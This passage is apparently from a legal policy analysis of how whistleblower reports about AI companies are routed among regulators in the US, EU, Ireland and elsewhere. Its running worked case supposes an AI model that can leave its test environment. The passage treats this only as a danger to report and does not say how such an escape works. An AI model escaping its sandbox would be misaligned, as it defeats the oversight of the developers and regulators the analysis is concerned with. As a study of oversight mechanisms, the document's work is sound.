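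The SEC was a sensible choice because its Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede people from communicating with the SEC about possible securities violations. Gitau and colleagues point out that the SEC does not have to show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. The company does not have to be publicly traded either. In 2023 the SEC used the rule against Monolith Resources, a private company that required departing staff to waive whistleblower awards. The rule gave the SEC power over the wording of OpenAI's contracts but not over the safety of its models.

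This complaint shows how a dispute about whether AI workers can give safety warnings can end up before a financial regulator. But the insiders had a real securities law issue to raise, and one complaint cannot show how often awards draw AI workers to the SEC.

Senator Chris Coons's office gave similar agreements as a reason for S. 1792, saying that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure terms had a "chilling effect" on reports to the federal government (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill would stop companies from using a contract to take away a worker's protection, but it would not ban them from writing such terms. Gitau and colleagues suggest a ban modeled on Rule 21F-17 that would cover reports to every recipient in the bill, because workers who do not know that a term is void may still obey it. The ban would remove one of the SEC's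 advantages over other recipients, but not its financial advantage.

### Who answers for the report

A critic of the broad clause could say that it leaves no agency responsible for a report. If a worker writes to five agencies, each can assume that another has taken the case. If the worker writes to one that lacks the power to act, the report is protected but leads to no action. Each additional recipient can also leak secret model details.

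Supporters can reply that narrowing the clause would not fix the first problem, because a report can also lead to no action under the UK's narrow list. Congress could protect a report to any agency and, in a separate section, require that agency to pass it to the competent authority. Workers would then keep their protection even if they chose the wrong agency.

This reply is convincing, but it depends on a duty to forward reports, which neither S. 1792 nor SA 6115's parent bill yet includes. As drafted, S. 1792 contains only the protection. The reply also doesn't address the worry about secrecy, since a duty to forward would send sensitive files to still more offices. LawAI's designated office for sensitive warnings would address that worry better.

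### The engineer's report under S. 1792

If S. 1792 were law and the engineer worked in the United States, the false statements to investors and customers would probably count as violations of federal law connected with AI. The network weakness might count as a security lapse if an outsider could have used it to steal the model. The exposure of customer data is less certain to count, because it may have broken only state law, and the bill covers only federal violations.

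The model's ability to leave its test environment would have to qualify as a substantial and specific danger to which the company failed to respond. The managers' false assurances would help show that failure, especially if the engineer had warned them first.

The engineer could then send the entire file to the SEC, which would be the natural choice because of the possible award. Nobody could object that customer complaints and escaping models are outside the SEC's jurisdiction. SEC staff might investigate only the statements to investors, and the bill would not require them to send the customer claims to the FTC.

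A careful engineer would therefore send copies to the FTC, the Justice Department and a congressional committee. The committee may be the most useful recipient for the escape itself, because it can question the company and the agencies about a danger that none of the agencies has power over. But it cannot order the company to fix the test environment.

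## A duty on every authority to forward: the EU model

The no-wrong-door rule is in Article 11(6) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which lawyers usually call the Whistleblower Directive. The rule requires an authority to forward a report that falls outside its remit. Each member state must write the directive's rules into national law.

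### The case for putting the burden on the state

Governments keep changing which agency handles which subject. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has generally been the only supervisor of a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the maker licensed the model from an unrelated company, a national authority usually supervises the chatbot. A national authority also supervises software that is part of a medical device, whoever developed the model.

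The argument for a no-wrong-door rule is that the state divided responsibilities among its agencies, so the state should fix the mistake when a worker reports to the wrong one. An official can find the right colleague and forward a file fairly quickly. The worker may have to pay a lawyer, tell the whole story again and risk exposure a second time, and some workers will give up. The danger they reported then remains for people who had no part in choosing where to report it. A forwarding duty also gives governments a reason to settle unclear responsibilities, because an official has to find someone to take each unclear case.

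The rule has drawbacks. Staff have to read misdirected reports closely enough to work out where they belong, each transfer exposes sensitive details to more people, and workers may take less care over where they report. But an office has to read at least part of a misdirected report anyway, and that work is wasted if the office then files the report away.

### What Article 11(6) requires

The duty applies to "any authority", which seems to include authorities the government never designated to receive reports. On a plain reading, a food inspectorate that received a warning about an AI model would have to pass it on.

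The duty applies only if the authority lacks "the competence to address the breach reported". The Directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful under the EU rules it covers, or that defeats their purpose. A danger that involves no such conduct falls outside the duty, although member states may extend their own laws further. Article 11(6) does not expressly cover reports that fall only partly within an authority's powers. The sensible reading treats each breach separately, so a data protection authority would keep a complaint about exposed data and pass on an allegation of investor fraud. An authority that wanted to avoid the work could argue that it had competence over the report and therefore had no duty to transfer it.

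It must send the report "within a reasonable time". The Directive gives no number of days.

The authority must also send the report "in a secure manner". The Directive does not define this phrase, but its rules for reporting channels give some idea of the standard. Channels must protect the completeness, integrity and confidentiality of the information and prevent unauthorized staff from accessing it. If a report reaches the wrong employee inside an authority, that employee must forward it promptly and unchanged. The equivalent between two authorities would be to send the original file, not just a summary, through a protected channel that reaches the staff who handle reports rather than a general inbox.

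Finally, the authority must tell the worker about the transfer "without delay". The worker can then contact the new authority, or point out that it is also the wrong one. But Article 11(6) requires only notice, so the worker cannot veto the transfer. An anonymous worker who leaves no means of contact cannot receive notice, and each member state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports.

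The Directive also protects workers who choose the wrong body more readily than British law does. The worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope, but does not have to believe that it falls within the recipient's remit. A worker who reports to a designated authority with the wrong remit should therefore keep protection. Protection is less certain if the authority has not been designated at all, because the Directive defines external reporting as reporting to "the competent authorities". The food inspectorate might have to forward the warning about the model even if the worker had lost protection by sending it there.

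### Acknowledgement, feedback and EU bodies

The authorities that a member state designates to receive reports have further duties:

- They must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the worker asks them not to or an acknowledgement would endanger the worker's identity.
- They must follow up diligently.
- They must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the worker what action they have taken or plan to take, and why.
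- They must tell the worker the final outcome of any investigation.
- They must transmit the information "in due time" to EU bodies with power over the matter, where EU or national law provides for this.

Member states may let authorities close a report about a clearly minor breach. They may also allow this for a repeat report that adds nothing meaningful to an earlier one, if the procedures on the earlier report have ended. In both cases the authority must give the worker its reasons.

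Under Article 11(6), a national authority that receives a report meant for another national authority must always forward it. The duty to inform EU bodies is weaker, because it applies only where another law provides for the transfer. This difference matters for AI because an EU body oversees the most capable models.

### How the Directive came to cover the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements" of the Act and to the protection of people who report them. Its planned starting date was August 2, 2026.

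In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's requirements. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the regulation left Article 87 unchanged. A briefing from the law firm A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that the provisions it did not postpone still began to apply on August 2. The Directive has therefore covered reports of AI Act infringements since that date.

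The postponement can still affect workers. The full set of rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, was originally due to apply on August 2. A company that ignores a duty before it applies has not infringed the Act, so until then a worker who reports the company may have to rely on another law that the Directive covers, such as product safety or data protection law.

National law may also lag behind. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, but the Directive works through national statutes. In a guide for AI insiders, Koivula and Koch warn that some member states may be slow to add the AI Act to those statutes. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the Directive already covered the AI Act, because the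 Act is itself a product safety law. A court might agree, but a worker caught by a delay in national law would be taking a risk by depending on that argument.

### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole power over more AI systems (the products that companies build on models). The table shows the division after those amendments.

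| Subject | Enforcing body |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| Systems that a company builds on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose model | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and in critical infrastructure | National authorities |
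| High-risk AI that financial institutions use in their financial services | Usually the national financial supervisor |
| High-risk AI for policing, border control, justice and elections | National data protection authority, or another with similar independence |
| Most other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |
| AI that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

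According to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 amendments, the exceptions exist because some matters need to stay with specialist national supervisors. The AI Office's exclusive power is also limited mainly to the companies that provide these systems. If a hospital or employer misuses a chatbot it bought from an AI developer, the national authority handles the misuse.

Data protection authorities keep their ordinary powers over personal data, whoever supervises the model. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents about certain high-risk systems from the market surveillance authority. If the documents are not enough to determine whether a company has broken the law, these bodies can ask that authority to organize a test, but they do not take over enforcement of the AI Act.

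A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess the matter. It must send the request through its country's single point of contact for the AI Act and include the company's name, the facts and the provisions at issue. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The procedure suits an authority that has already done some investigating, because it requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspicion, which an alarming but unverified report may not supply. The procedure covers AI systems but not the models themselves. For models, a national authority can ask the Commission to act when it needs that help with its own tasks.

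If a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system to the AI Office, the Office must "promptly transmit" the relevant information to the authority in the provider's member state. The AI Act contains no matching rule for a worker's report of the same incident.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office's secure channel for insiders has its own timetable. According to Pingen, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the worker within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the report. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Workers can receive these replies while staying anonymous, because the tool has a two-way inbox.

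Some reports will fall outside the Office's powers. The Commission's invitation to insiders, as AIWI quotes it, covers possible infringements of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The Office cannot enforce consumer or securities law and has no general power over threats to public trust.

According to AIWI, the Office will advise workers on whether the channel suits their concern and refer out-of-scope cases to "appropriate member state channels". The Office needs the worker's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it knows them well but is not an independent source on them. AIWI acknowledges that it cannot verify how the Office carries out its promises.

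The Office runs a separate tool for complaints from the public, which does not accept anonymous submissions. If a complaint falls outside its remit, the Office tells the person and "may" refer the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or a fundamental rights body, if this is appropriate and the person has agreed in advance (European Commission, *AI Act Complaint Tool*). Under a third channel, for companies that build products on other developers' models, the Office promises only to inform the sender in such cases (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*). That is enough for a company with lawyers, but a referral is much more useful to an insider.

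### Whether the duty binds the AI Office

Article 11(6) of the EU Directive probably does not bind the AI Office. It begins "Member States shall ensure", and the Office is part of the European Commission, which no member state controls. The Directive also defines a competent authority as a national authority. Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies, but it does not set rules for how those bodies handle the reports.

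A worker's lawyer could argue that the AI Office does have a duty to forward reports, but a court would have to stretch two texts to find one. The first is Article 87, which applies the Directive to the reporting of infringements without exempting reports to the Office, and which is part of a regulation that can bind EU institutions as well as member states. But Article 87 applies the Directive as it stands, including the definition that limits competent authorities to national ones. The second is the preamble to the 2026 amendments, which gives the Office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority" for the AI systems it supervises. If a national authority in that role has to forward reports, perhaps the Office does too, but that passage concerns the Office's enforcement powers.

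The AI Office's promise to refer reports is therefore voluntary, and a worker has no clear way to enforce it. Transfers from national authorities to the Office depend on whether EU or national law provides for them. The no-wrong-door rule is strong between two authorities in the same country but much weaker between national authorities and the Office.

Workers also have a reason to start with a national authority. The Directive requires member states to protect people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as people who report to national ones. But the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)269* (2024), part of its review of national laws, found that some member states had not explicitly provided this protection. Several others wrongly required workers to report inside the company first, or allowed direct outside reports only in certain circumstances. Koivula and Koch expected workers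 to be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could then refer the case to an EU body. They wrote before the AI Office opened its tool, but the tool did not change national law. A cautious worker with a warning about a model may therefore send it first to an authority that cannot act on it, and then depend on the weaker of the two forwarding duties.

### Weaker and stronger rules elsewhere

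Under Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act, a government body that receives a report by mistake only has to tell the worker which body to send it to. If the worker then gives up, the right body never gets the report. But the worker keeps control over who sees it, which Article 11(6) of the EU directive does not guarantee.

Luxembourg, which has to apply the Directive, also offers signposting. Its reporting office, OSIG, helps to identify the authority that will investigate a report, but does not investigate reports itself. If it cannot help, it explains why and, where possible, gives the worker contact details for a service that can.

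New Zealand's Protected Disclosures (Protection of Whistleblowers) Act 2022 allows, but does not require, the recipient of a report to refer it to another body. The recipient must first consult the worker and that body. The Act also sets a target of 20 working days for the recipient to consider the report, deal with it and tell the worker what it has done or is doing.

New Zealand's rule is weaker than the EU's in one respect, because a recipient may decide not to refer a report. But its consultation requirement solves a problem that Article 11(6) leaves open. An EU authority can send a report to a second authority that also believes it lacks competence, and the second must then forward it, possibly back to the first. If the first authority had to consult the second before sending the report, it would discover the disagreement while it still had the file. The best rule would probably combine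 the EU's compulsory transfer with New Zealand's consultation, and keep the first authority responsible until another accepted the report.

### How long is a reasonable time?

Critics of the EU rule can object that "a reasonable time" is too vague to enforce. An authority could hold a warning about an AI model for two months, forward it after the company had released the model, and say it needed the time to identify the right recipient. Courts in different member states could also disagree about what is reasonable.

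A defender could answer that some reports take much longer to route than others. A complaint about a leaked customer list has an obvious destination, while a report about an escaping model may need technical review first. A fixed deadline long enough for the hard cases would invite delay in the easy ones.

The Directive's other deadlines also limit how long an authority can delay. A designated authority has to acknowledge the report within seven days, which makes it hard to claim months later that nobody noticed it. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it has to tell the worker what action it has taken or plans to take, and the Directive's preamble gives referral to another authority as an example. If the authority misses this deadline, the worker may be able to go public with legal protection, as Koivula and Koch explain, though many member states restrict this option. An authority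 that wants to keep a matter out of the press therefore has a reason to forward it.

This answer works for most subjects but is less persuasive for AI. Three months is a long time if a company is about to release a dangerous model. The Directive also does not make clear whether the three months start again when the second authority receives the report. The deadlines apply only to designated authorities, so a body outside that group has no deadline.

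A better rule would set a short deadline for deciding which authority is competent and allow more time for the investigation. The AI Office's promise to decide this within fourteen working days suggests that such a deadline is workable, even for technical reports. The deadline could be added as part of the review and possible amendment of the Directive, on which NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, has made a submission.

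There is less evidence on how the existing rule performs. The European Commission's 2024 review did not cover how the Directive works in practice, because many member states had adopted it late and little useful information was available.

### The engineer's report in the EU

If the engineer in the worked case had an employment contract under the law of a member state, the engineer could send the whole file to the national data protection authority. That authority would keep the parts about the exposure of customers' data and the network weakness that caused it. It would have to send the securities regulator the parts about false statements to investors, and the consumer authority the parts about false statements to customers, because the Directive covers both subjects. The engineer should hear about each transfer without delay. In Britain, the engineer would have to write to each regulator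 separately.

The model's ability to leave its test environment is harder to route. If the AI Act applies, this part belongs with the AI Office, as does the question of whether the developer adequately protected the model against attack. The data protection authority would have to find a legal basis for sending the report to an EU body, so the engineer should also report this part directly to the AI Office, after checking that national law protects reports to EU bodies. If it does not, the engineer could use the tool anonymously, or give this part to the national market surveillance authority and ask it to approach the Office.

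The AI Act may not yet apply to the model, however, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion should not be a problem if the company already sells the model, but if the model is still in the laboratory, its escape may not count as an infringement. Koivula and Koch likewise consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The engineer would still have a good argument for protection, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within its scope. The managers' assurances to customers would support that belief, since they suggest that the model was on sale or close to it.

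An engineer in California could use the AI Office's tool too, but without the EU's protection against retaliation, as AIWI points out.

The engineer should learn within fourteen working days whether the Office considers itself competent. If the Office decides that the model is still in testing and outside the Act, it could refer the exposed data and the misleading statements to national authorities, but there may be no authority to which it could refer the escape.

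## One office that receives and assigns reports

A duty to forward reports works only if staff at each authority know what the other authorities do. With a single intake office, only one team needs this knowledge. Ireland has had such an office, the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner (OPDC), since January 2023. In 2024, researchers proposed one for the United States that would handle only reports of dangerous AI capabilities.

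### The case for one office

A single intake office gives workers only one address to remember. An engineer may report wrongdoing once in a career, and a food inspectorate may receive a misdirected warning about an AI model once in a decade. Neither has much reason to learn where such a warning belongs. Intake staff route reports every working day, so they can apply what they learn from one mistake to the next report.

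A single intake office also makes clear who must find a recipient for the report. Under a forwarding duty, several authorities can pass a report along, and each can claim to have met its obligation. An intake office has to find an authority to take the report or explain to the worker why it could not.

The strongest argument for a single intake office is probably that it builds up a record of reports in one place. Suppose three engineers at one developer each go to a different regulator, one about a data leak, one about a false claim to customers and one about an escaping model. Each regulator would have only one complaint, but an intake office would have all three and could see that they concern the same company. According to OPDC's *Annual Report 2025*, the Irish office received three anonymous reports that year raising similar concerns about the same private employer.

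Such a record can also expose gaps in jurisdiction. The Irish Commissioner warned about the weak regulation of home care, and in December 2025 a bill appeared that would require providers to register and meet national standards. The warnings may not have caused the bill, and similar warnings about accommodation centres for asylum seekers had led to no visible progress by April 2026.

Ireland's record is incomplete, however, because workers can still report directly to a regulator on the country's list of prescribed persons. The Commissioner sees those reports only if the regulator passes them on.

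### Ireland's procedure, step by step

The Commissioner is also Ireland's Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies. The rules are in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), an updated text of the statute. A report goes through these steps:

1. The worker can ask for advice before reporting, by phone, by email or in person. Transparency International Ireland, an independent organization, also runs a helpline and a legal advice centre.
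2. The worker submits the report. Ministers who receive a report must send it to the Commissioner within 10 days, without considering its contents.
3. The Commissioner acknowledges the report within seven days, as the EU directive requires.
4. Staff work out who should have the report. They can ask possible recipients about their powers without revealing who the worker is.
5. Within 14 days, the Commissioner sends the report to a recipient and tells the worker where it has gone and why. The Commissioner can extend this period in exceptional cases.
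6. The recipient has seven days to object that the matter is outside its remit. The Commissioner then has 14 days to accept the objection and find someone else, or to reject it. That decision is final.

The advice matters because a worker cannot withdraw a report after submitting it, as guidance from the OPDC warns.

The Commissioner must first look for a suitable prescribed person. If there is none, or if sending the report to one would put the worker or the evidence at serious risk, the Commissioner can choose an "other suitable person", such as a government department or the head of an organization. That person then has legal duties to deal with the report, even though no minister has put that person on the list of prescribed persons.

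This power fixes a weakness of the British list, which only ministers can extend. Ireland's health and social care inspectorate, HIQA, became responsible for monitoring some accommodation centres for asylum seekers, but its entry on the Irish list did not change. When a worker at one centre reported concerns to HIQA, it sent the report to the Commissioner so that the worker's legal protection would not be in doubt. The Commissioner sent it straight back to HIQA as an "other suitable person". The process was clumsy, but the report reached the right body and the worker remained protected. An Irish AI regulator that was missing from the list could receive reports in the same way.

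The Commissioner can also split a report. In one case, a worker accused a company of fraud, tax offences and importing products without the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The tax authority, which received the report, kept the parts within its remit and passed the rest to the Commissioner, who sent it to the national standards body. That body objected that it had no power to investigate or prosecute the offences. The Commissioner agreed and sent the report to the consumer protection authority, which accepted it.

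The agency assigned the report, not the office, is responsible for checking whether the sender is legally a worker and whether there is any evidence for the allegations.

### The Commissioner as last resort

If no suitable recipient exists, the Commissioner must accept the report. The Commissioner first assesses whether there is some evidence of wrongdoing, and can close the case if there is none or if it is a minor or repeat report that the EU directive lets authorities close.

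In the cases that remain, the Commissioner can demand documents, require people to attend and answer questions, and enter business premises. If someone refuses to cooperate, the office can go to court. But it cannot punish anyone or order a company to change what it does, so it has to refer proven wrongdoing to a body that can.

Some matters have no such body. The OPDC accepted reports about sports and social clubs because it could find nobody else to take them, and it expects its follow-up to achieve little. An office of last resort guarantees that someone examines the report, which none of the other designs does, but it does not fix the lack of enforcement.

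### The December 2024 judgment

Irish law gives the recipient, but not the worker, a right to object to the Commissioner's choice. A worker who disagrees has to ask the High Court to review it.

In the first such case, a worker challenged the Commissioner's decision to send a report to a particular government department and the department's decision to close it as repetitive. The court ruled on December 12, 2024. According to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2024*, the ruling confirmed that the Commissioner has broad discretion in choosing recipients. The ruling is probably Nolan's (2024) judgment in *Mc Loughlin -v- Minister for Enterprise Trade and Employment & Anor*, which has the same date.

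The Act's wording also supports this, since it requires the Commissioner to pick a prescribed person "whom the Commissioner considers appropriate". A worker who shows only that another body would have been a better choice will therefore probably lose. This discretion lets the office work quickly, but it means workers who use the office give up control over who reads their report.

The ruling may not have settled the matter. The High Court has since decided other cases involving the Commissioner, including *McLoughlin -v- The Protected Disclosures Commissioner and Ors* (O'Donnell, 2026) and *Cahill and Anor -v- Office Of Protected Disclosures Commissioner and Ors* (Ferriter, 2026).

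Another applicant argued that the Commissioner should have investigated her report himself instead of sending it to the top official at the Department of Defence. The High Court has ruled that the Commissioner may use confidential documents to defend that decision, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court: Protected Disclosures Commissioner can exhibit disclosures in aid of his defence*. In April 2026, the OPDC expected a hearing on the main dispute later that year.

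### What the office can make an agency do

The Irish Commissioner can require an agency to take a report but cannot ensure that it investigates well. The agency must initially assess the report, take appropriate action if it finds evidence of wrongdoing, and give the worker feedback by the EU directive's deadlines. The feedback period runs from the first acknowledgement, so transferring the report does not restart it, though the directive is unclear on this point.

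Once the recipient accepts the report, the Commissioner's role ends. The office does not supervise the follow-up or hear appeals about it, so its records show what workers alleged, but usually not whether the allegations were true or what happened next.

According to IRN's *Teething problems flagged with protected disclosures reporting regime* (2024), the Commissioner found in the office's first year that some organizations receiving reports were reading the law narrowly to avoid dealing with them.

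Others doubt that such an office can do much. In a written answer in Dáil Éireann's *Protected Disclosures* (2024), the housing minister complained that the Commissioner had sent the department several reports about local authorities, even though the department had explained in detail why the authorities themselves were more suitable recipients. The minister had only limited powers to investigate local authorities, and a whistleblower report did not automatically trigger them. The department still assessed every report and investigated where appropriate, but the Commissioner's decision to send it a report could not give it new powers.

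Germany's federal external reporting office, at the Federal Office of Justice, began work in July 2023 under the Whistleblower Protection Act. The financial supervisor and the competition authority run separate offices for reports in their own fields. Before it hands over a case, the federal office can check a report more thoroughly than its Irish counterpart can, by asking the employer, other people and public authorities for information. But it cannot order the receiving authority to open an investigation.

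South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission has more influence after it refers a report. Under the country's anti-corruption law, an agency that receives a corruption report from the Commission normally has 60 days to finish its investigation and must then tell the Commission the result. If the Commission considers the investigation inadequate, it can request another. A warning about an AI company would more likely fall under a separate law on public interest reports. That law covers violations of a long list of statutes, so it might not apply to dangerous conduct that violates none of them.

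Ireland would benefit from adopting the Korean duty to report back. It would show the Commissioner which agencies regularly close the reports they receive, so the office could send later reports elsewhere. It would not turn the Commissioner into an appeals body.

### The 2024 proposal for a US coordinator

The best-developed plan for an AI intake office came from O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. It concerned capabilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety but might also have defensive uses, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The plan had three groups:

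- "Finders" discover the capability. They include AI company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers.
- A "coordinator" collects the reports, sorts them and passes on the noteworthy ones.
- "Defenders", such as government agencies and AI companies, act on them.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for Congress from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed the Bureau of Industry and Security as coordinator. The bureau, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, was already receiving some reports from AI companies under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But it had neither the responsibility nor the resources to distribute them.

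FAS gives an example in which a company finds that its new model can break into simulated computer systems on its own. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency confirms the finding and arranges for the company and infrastructure operators to use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

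Other agencies would lead working groups on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over AI. If a capability fitted none of the groups, the US AI Safety Institute would handle it until a more suitable agency emerged. The most severe threats would go to the president and the National Security Council. Unlike the Irish system, the plan tried to assign each danger to an agency before any report arrived.

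FAS estimated that the office would need $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Most reports would come from the 5 to 10 companies building the most advanced models. Congress would require those companies to report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the office would adapt existing whistleblower protections.

The mandatory company reports could be the most valuable part of the proposal for a whistleblower. If a company reported that its model passed a safety test and an engineer reported that it failed, the coordinator would have both accounts and could ask the company to explain the difference. But the proposal focused on moving technical information quickly, and it covered protecting workers and keeping them informed in much less detail than Irish law does.

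Congress never created the coordinator. FAS had warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Later that year, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI part of the coordinator's role, but only for reports from companies.

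The risk has also grown. In 2024, FAS had no immediate concern that the most advanced models could meaningfully help attackers or cause severe accidents, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

### Objections to a single office

An intake office adds a step, and everyone who uses it waits in the same queue. In Ireland, a disputed report can take 35 days to reach its final recipient: 14 for the first choice of recipient, 7 for the objection and 14 for the decision. The wait is longer if the first period is extended, and could be too long when the danger is urgent.

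The OPDC wants more flexible deadlines because 14 calendar days leave only about ten working days to research unfamiliar law. It adds that workers increasingly use AI tools to write their reports, which makes many reports longer and sometimes introduces false legal references. Shorter deadlines could therefore send more reports to the wrong body. A separate fast track for urgent dangers would be better than one deadline for every report, and keeping direct routes to regulators open would help workers who already know which one to contact.

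Political capture is a more serious worry. If a government weakens one regulator, workers can try another, but a government that controls the only intake office can slow or misdirect every report. The Irish Act helps by making the Commissioner independent. But the government still controls the rules, and the Commissioner has complained about the deadlines for four years without getting them changed.

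The risk would be greater in the Commerce Department, where officials answer to the president. A president can easily end a reporting system that depends on an executive order, as the fate of Biden's order shows. A coordinator created by statute would be harder to remove. FAS also suggested an independent coordinator as a fallback, perhaps at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. An independent coordinator would be somewhat removed from the president but would have less authority over agencies.

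Critics can also point out that a general office has no expertise of its own. The OPDC accepts that recipients usually know their sector better than it could. Its defenders can answer that choosing a recipient requires knowing agencies' powers, not judging the allegation, and that objections correct some of the mistakes. This answer is good for a report about unsafe products but weaker for AI, where staff may not recognize from a technical description of a test failure that a model can escape. An intake office that handles AI reports would need a few people who understand models, or a safe way to consult a body that has them.

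### The engineer's report in Ireland

Suppose the engineer from the worked case is employed at the developer's Irish office. The engineer could phone the Commissioner's staff for advice and then send them the whole file. The OPDC encourages workers to write short reports in their own words and discourages them from sending copies to many recipients. Under the US bill, a careful engineer would do almost the opposite.

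The Commissioner would probably split the file, sending the allegations about exposed customer data and the network weakness to the Data Protection Commission, those about statements to investors to the Central Bank, and those about statements to customers to the consumer protection authority. Each agency would know that others had received the report. The claim over the dismissal would go separately to the Workplace Relations Commission.

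The concern about the model's ability to leave its test environment would take more work to assign. The European Union's AI Office may have the power to act, but the Commissioner probably could not choose it as an "other suitable person", since an Irish statute can hardly impose duties on an EU body. An Irish authority with powers under the AI Act, or the government department responsible for AI policy, would be a more likely choice. Either could object that it has no power over a model still in testing.

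If the Commissioner agreed and found no other body to take this part of the report, the office would have to handle it itself. It could demand the test records, inspect the company's premises and tell the government about the gap in the law. It could refer its findings to a body with enforcement powers, if one existed, but it could not stop the company from releasing the model.

The proposed US coordinator, by contrast, would have sent the escape to the working group on loss of control. The false statements and the exposed data would have fallen outside the coordinator's job, so the engineer would have had to report them elsewhere.

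## Should the Department of Labor pass on the safety warning?

An engineer who loses a job after warning about an AI model may have to report the same facts to two agencies. The warning should go to a regulator, while the retaliation complaint usually goes to the Department of Labor. The complaint has to describe the warning, because the department can't decide whether a company punished a worker for a report without knowing what the worker reported. The department therefore receives information about a danger it has no power to correct.

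The Department of Labor could treat the safety warning in a retaliation complaint purely as evidence in an employment dispute, or it could also send the warning to an agency that understands the danger. The choice matters most when the worker never approached a regulator. Both the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect workers who told only a supervisor. If the supervisor then fires the worker, the retaliation complaint may be the government's first notice of the problem.

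### One investigator for many industries

OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handles these complaints, investigates retaliation under more than twenty federal statutes. The statutes cover subjects such as trucking, railroads, nuclear power, consumer products, food safety, consumer finance and securities fraud. Other agencies police the conduct that workers report.

Congress built whistleblower protections one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, and presents the AI bill as a continuation of these laws. The laws have similar procedures. Workers typically file with the Secretary of Labor, and an investigation follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*.

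The AI bill would add another industry to OSHA's caseload without giving OSHA any power over AI.

### The aviation procedure

The AI bill does not set out a full procedure for retaliation complaints. It borrows one from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which Congress passed in 2000 to protect workers who report air safety problems. An aviation complaint goes through these steps:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation.
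2. The Secretary sends written notice to the employer and to the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety. The notice describes the allegations and the substance of the evidence.
3. OSHA screens the complaint. It dismisses the case unless the worker makes an initial showing that the safety report contributed to the punishment. It also stops if the employer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.
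4. OSHA investigates and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe the complaint. It has 60 days from receiving the complaint, and the employer can respond in writing and present witnesses' statements.
5. If OSHA finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order, which can give the worker the job back. Either side has 30 days to object and request a hearing, but an objection does not suspend the order to reinstate the worker.
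6. After a hearing before an administrative law judge, the Secretary has 120 days to issue a final order. Anyone the order harms then has 60 days to appeal to a federal court.

The FAA receives its notice before OSHA screens the complaint, so it learns about cases that OSHA later dismisses. This is the right order for safety because a complaint can fail even when the aircraft part is faulty, for example if the worker filed too late or the company was already closing the worker's department.

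Early notice also makes it harder for a company to hide a danger by settling. The worker, the employer and the Secretary can settle at any time before the final order. If the FAA had to wait for OSHA's findings, a company could settle first, and the only government file on the danger might close with the case.

Section 42121 does not require the FAA to investigate the warning, reply to OSHA or contact the worker after receiving the notice. The section does let a court order the Secretary of Labor to carry out any duty it makes compulsory, which should include sending the notice.

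In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA a second role. If an employer disobeys a final order from the Department of Labor, the Secretary of Labor and the FAA must consult each other about what to do. The Secretary can sue the employer, and the FAA, as its safety regulator, can impose a civil penalty.

### The exception in the AI bill

The AI bill's sponsors made an exception to the aviation procedure, which would otherwise have sent warnings about AI models to the FAA. Under the bill, the notice goes to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer".

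The exception removes the FAA and does not replace it with another agency. The AI company would have a statutory right to learn what the worker alleged and what evidence supported it, but no agency with technical knowledge would.

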